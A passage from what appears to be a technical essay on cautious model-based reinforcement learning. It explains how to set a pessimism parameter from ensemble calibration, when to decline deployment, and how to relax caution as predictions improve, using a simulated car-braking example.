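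In the example with ten particles, the ensemble's estimate of the chance of plan A's bad outcome was 30 percent, and plan B became the better choice above 44 percent. The threshold is 1.48 times the estimate, so the agent switches to plan B at a γ of about 32. A designer can therefore choose γ by estimating how far off the ensemble's proportions could be.

The designer can therefore use the distance estimate to predict k. In each calibration environment, the designer can record how often outcomes fall in the worst tenth of the ensemble's predictions. If that happens 25 percent of the time in environments with a certain score, k is 2.5 and γ should be 60 for a target with the same score.

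### Counting uncertainty twice, or not at all

The choice of score matters because the spread of the particles already affects how pessimistic a given γ is. Suppose a plan's predicted returns are normally distributed around 60. With γ at 50, the worst half average 56 if the standard deviation is 5 and 44 if it is 20, so the deduction grows from 4 to 16 without any change in γ. If the agent also raises γ to 70 because its networks disagree, it counts the same disagreement twice, and the deduction grows to 23.

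Raising γ makes sense when the ensemble's spread is too narrow, not when it is wide. The score used to set γ should therefore compare the ensemble's actual errors with its predicted errors. The frequency of outcomes in the worst tenth is one such score.

The opposite problem arises when the particles agree but are all wrong. On the wet road, for example, the car travels 0.16 metres in each step of braking, while its dry-road networks all predict about 0.10. In one plan, the car brakes for five steps, and every particle predicts that it will stop 0.2 metres short of the road's edge. If the error is the same at each step, the car travels 0.3 metres further than predicted and ends up 0.1 metres over the edge.

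No value of γ would prevent this. Even the worst particle stops short, so ignoring the better ones doesn't change the predicted outcome. A larger λ₂ wouldn't help either, because no network predicts a catastrophe and the penalty is therefore zero whatever its weight.

The agent has to change the predictions instead. Once it has measured the error of 0.06 metres, it can add that to each braking step in its simulations. The plan then crosses the edge in simulation too, so the planner brakes earlier. Before it has any measurements, the agent can treat the edge as half a metre closer than it is, or limit its speed. With 20 particles from a well-calibrated ensemble, the real outcome should be worse than all of them about once in 21 steps. If the real outcome is worse much more often than that, raising γ won't be enough and the agent needs to change the predictions.

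### From an estimate to a decision

Since equal distances can require different settings, the calibration map should predict what happens at each setting rather than one distance for all of them. In an example with invented figures, a designer has run the driving agent at three values of γ in the calibration environments and mapped its score to the chance of a crash at each value, with a 95 percent upper limit. The first episode in the target is worth up to 100 points. A crash forfeits the return and deducts a further 300 or 1,000 points, depending on the car.

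| Option | Return without a crash | Chance of a crash, estimate | Chance of a crash, upper limit | Value at the estimate, cost 300 | Value at the upper limit, cost 300 | Value at the upper limit, cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 100 | 10% | 30% | 60 | −20 | −230 |
| γ = 50 | 85 | 5% | 15% | 66 | 27 | −78 |
| γ = 70 | 70 | 4% | 8% | 55 | 40 | −16 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

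If the penalty for a crash is 300, the value of γ = 50 at the estimate is 0.95 × 85 − 0.05 × 300 ≈ 66, the highest of any setting. At the upper limit, γ = 70 has the highest value. If the penalty is 1,000, every setting has a negative value at the upper limit, and the agent should stay out of the target environment until somebody has collected more evidence or trained it on a wider range of cars.

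However, always planning for the upper limit can be too cautious. At a cost of 1,000, γ = 50 has a value of 31 under the estimate and γ = 70 has a value of 27. Suppose the upper limit is correct with probability q and the estimate is correct otherwise. Then γ = 50 is best only if q is below about 5 percent, and not deploying is best only if q is above 64 percent. Between those values, the designer should deploy the car at γ = 70. This setting does tolerably well whichever figure is correct, but the designer would not have chosen it by planning for either figure alone.

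If the designer trusts the calibration, averaging over the uncertainty in this way is better than using the upper limit. One reason to use the upper limit instead is that the calibration may not apply to a target with a new kind of change. The upper limit is more sensible when the score is higher than any in the calibration set or when a crash is irreversible, though it may still be too low.

The option not to deploy also covers the far end of the range, such as the longest poles, where caution hardly helps. There, a table like this one would show large negative values in every row but the last, even if caution itself reduced performance very little. A rule that can only raise or lower γ cannot decide against deployment.

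The designer may find it easier to choose an acceptable crash rate than a penalty for each crash. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard method, which fixes a limit, here on the crash rate, and learns the penalty weight λ along with the policy. The weight rises while the rate is above the limit and falls when it is below. CARL (State) suits this approach because Zhang and colleagues derive its score from a limit on the predicted number of catastrophes. The agent breaks the limit many times while λ is being learned, so this step belongs in the calibration environments, and the agent would enter the target with λ already set.

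### Relaxing as the model improves

The initial level of caution should be kept only while little is known about the target environment. Zhang and colleagues' half-cheetah results are tentative evidence for this. The lowest and most cautious voting threshold, β = 0.25, gave the highest rewards at the start of adaptation because the robot kept its head off the floor for longer. By the end, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 gave higher rewards.

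The agent should decide when to relax its caution using the prediction error of the ensemble it keeps refitting, not that of the frozen copy. It has to compute the error on each transition before fitting the ensemble to that transition, because a network's error is too low on data it has already been fitted to.

Suppose a well-calibrated ensemble would see 10 percent of outcomes fall in its worst tenth. The agent counts how many do, takes a 95 percent upper limit on the true rate, divides it by 10 percent to get k, and converts k to γ:

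| Latest transitions | Outcomes in the worst tenth | Upper limit on the rate | k | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first 20 | 5 (25%) | 46% | 4.6 | 78 |
| next 40 | 6 (15%) | 27% | 2.7 | 64 |
| next 100 | 10 (10%) | 16% | 1.6 | 39 |

Caution falls because the predictions improve and because more of them have been checked. In the last row, the ensemble appears perfectly calibrated, but γ is still 39 because 100 transitions are too few to rule out that bad outcomes are 1.6 times as common as predicted.

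These limits assume that transitions are independent, but neighbouring ones aren't, so the true limits are higher. Errors in the same direction also add up over a 25-step plan, so single-step errors understate how far the plan can go wrong. Where data allow, the agent should compare whole predicted paths with the paths it took.

The agent should also lower γ more slowly than it raises it, because it may crash if it lowers γ too early, whereas waiting too long only loses some return on each episode. It can wait for several good batches in a row before each reduction and restore the earlier setting after one bad batch.

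Even a long run of accurate predictions covers only what the cautious agent has done. A car that has driven around the track at 1 metre per second has learned little about braking from 3 metres per second. Lowering γ lets the car drive faster, into states where the accuracy gained so far may not hold. It is safer to reduce γ in small steps, check the errors at each new speed, and keep the old setting for any plan that goes beyond the speeds already tested.
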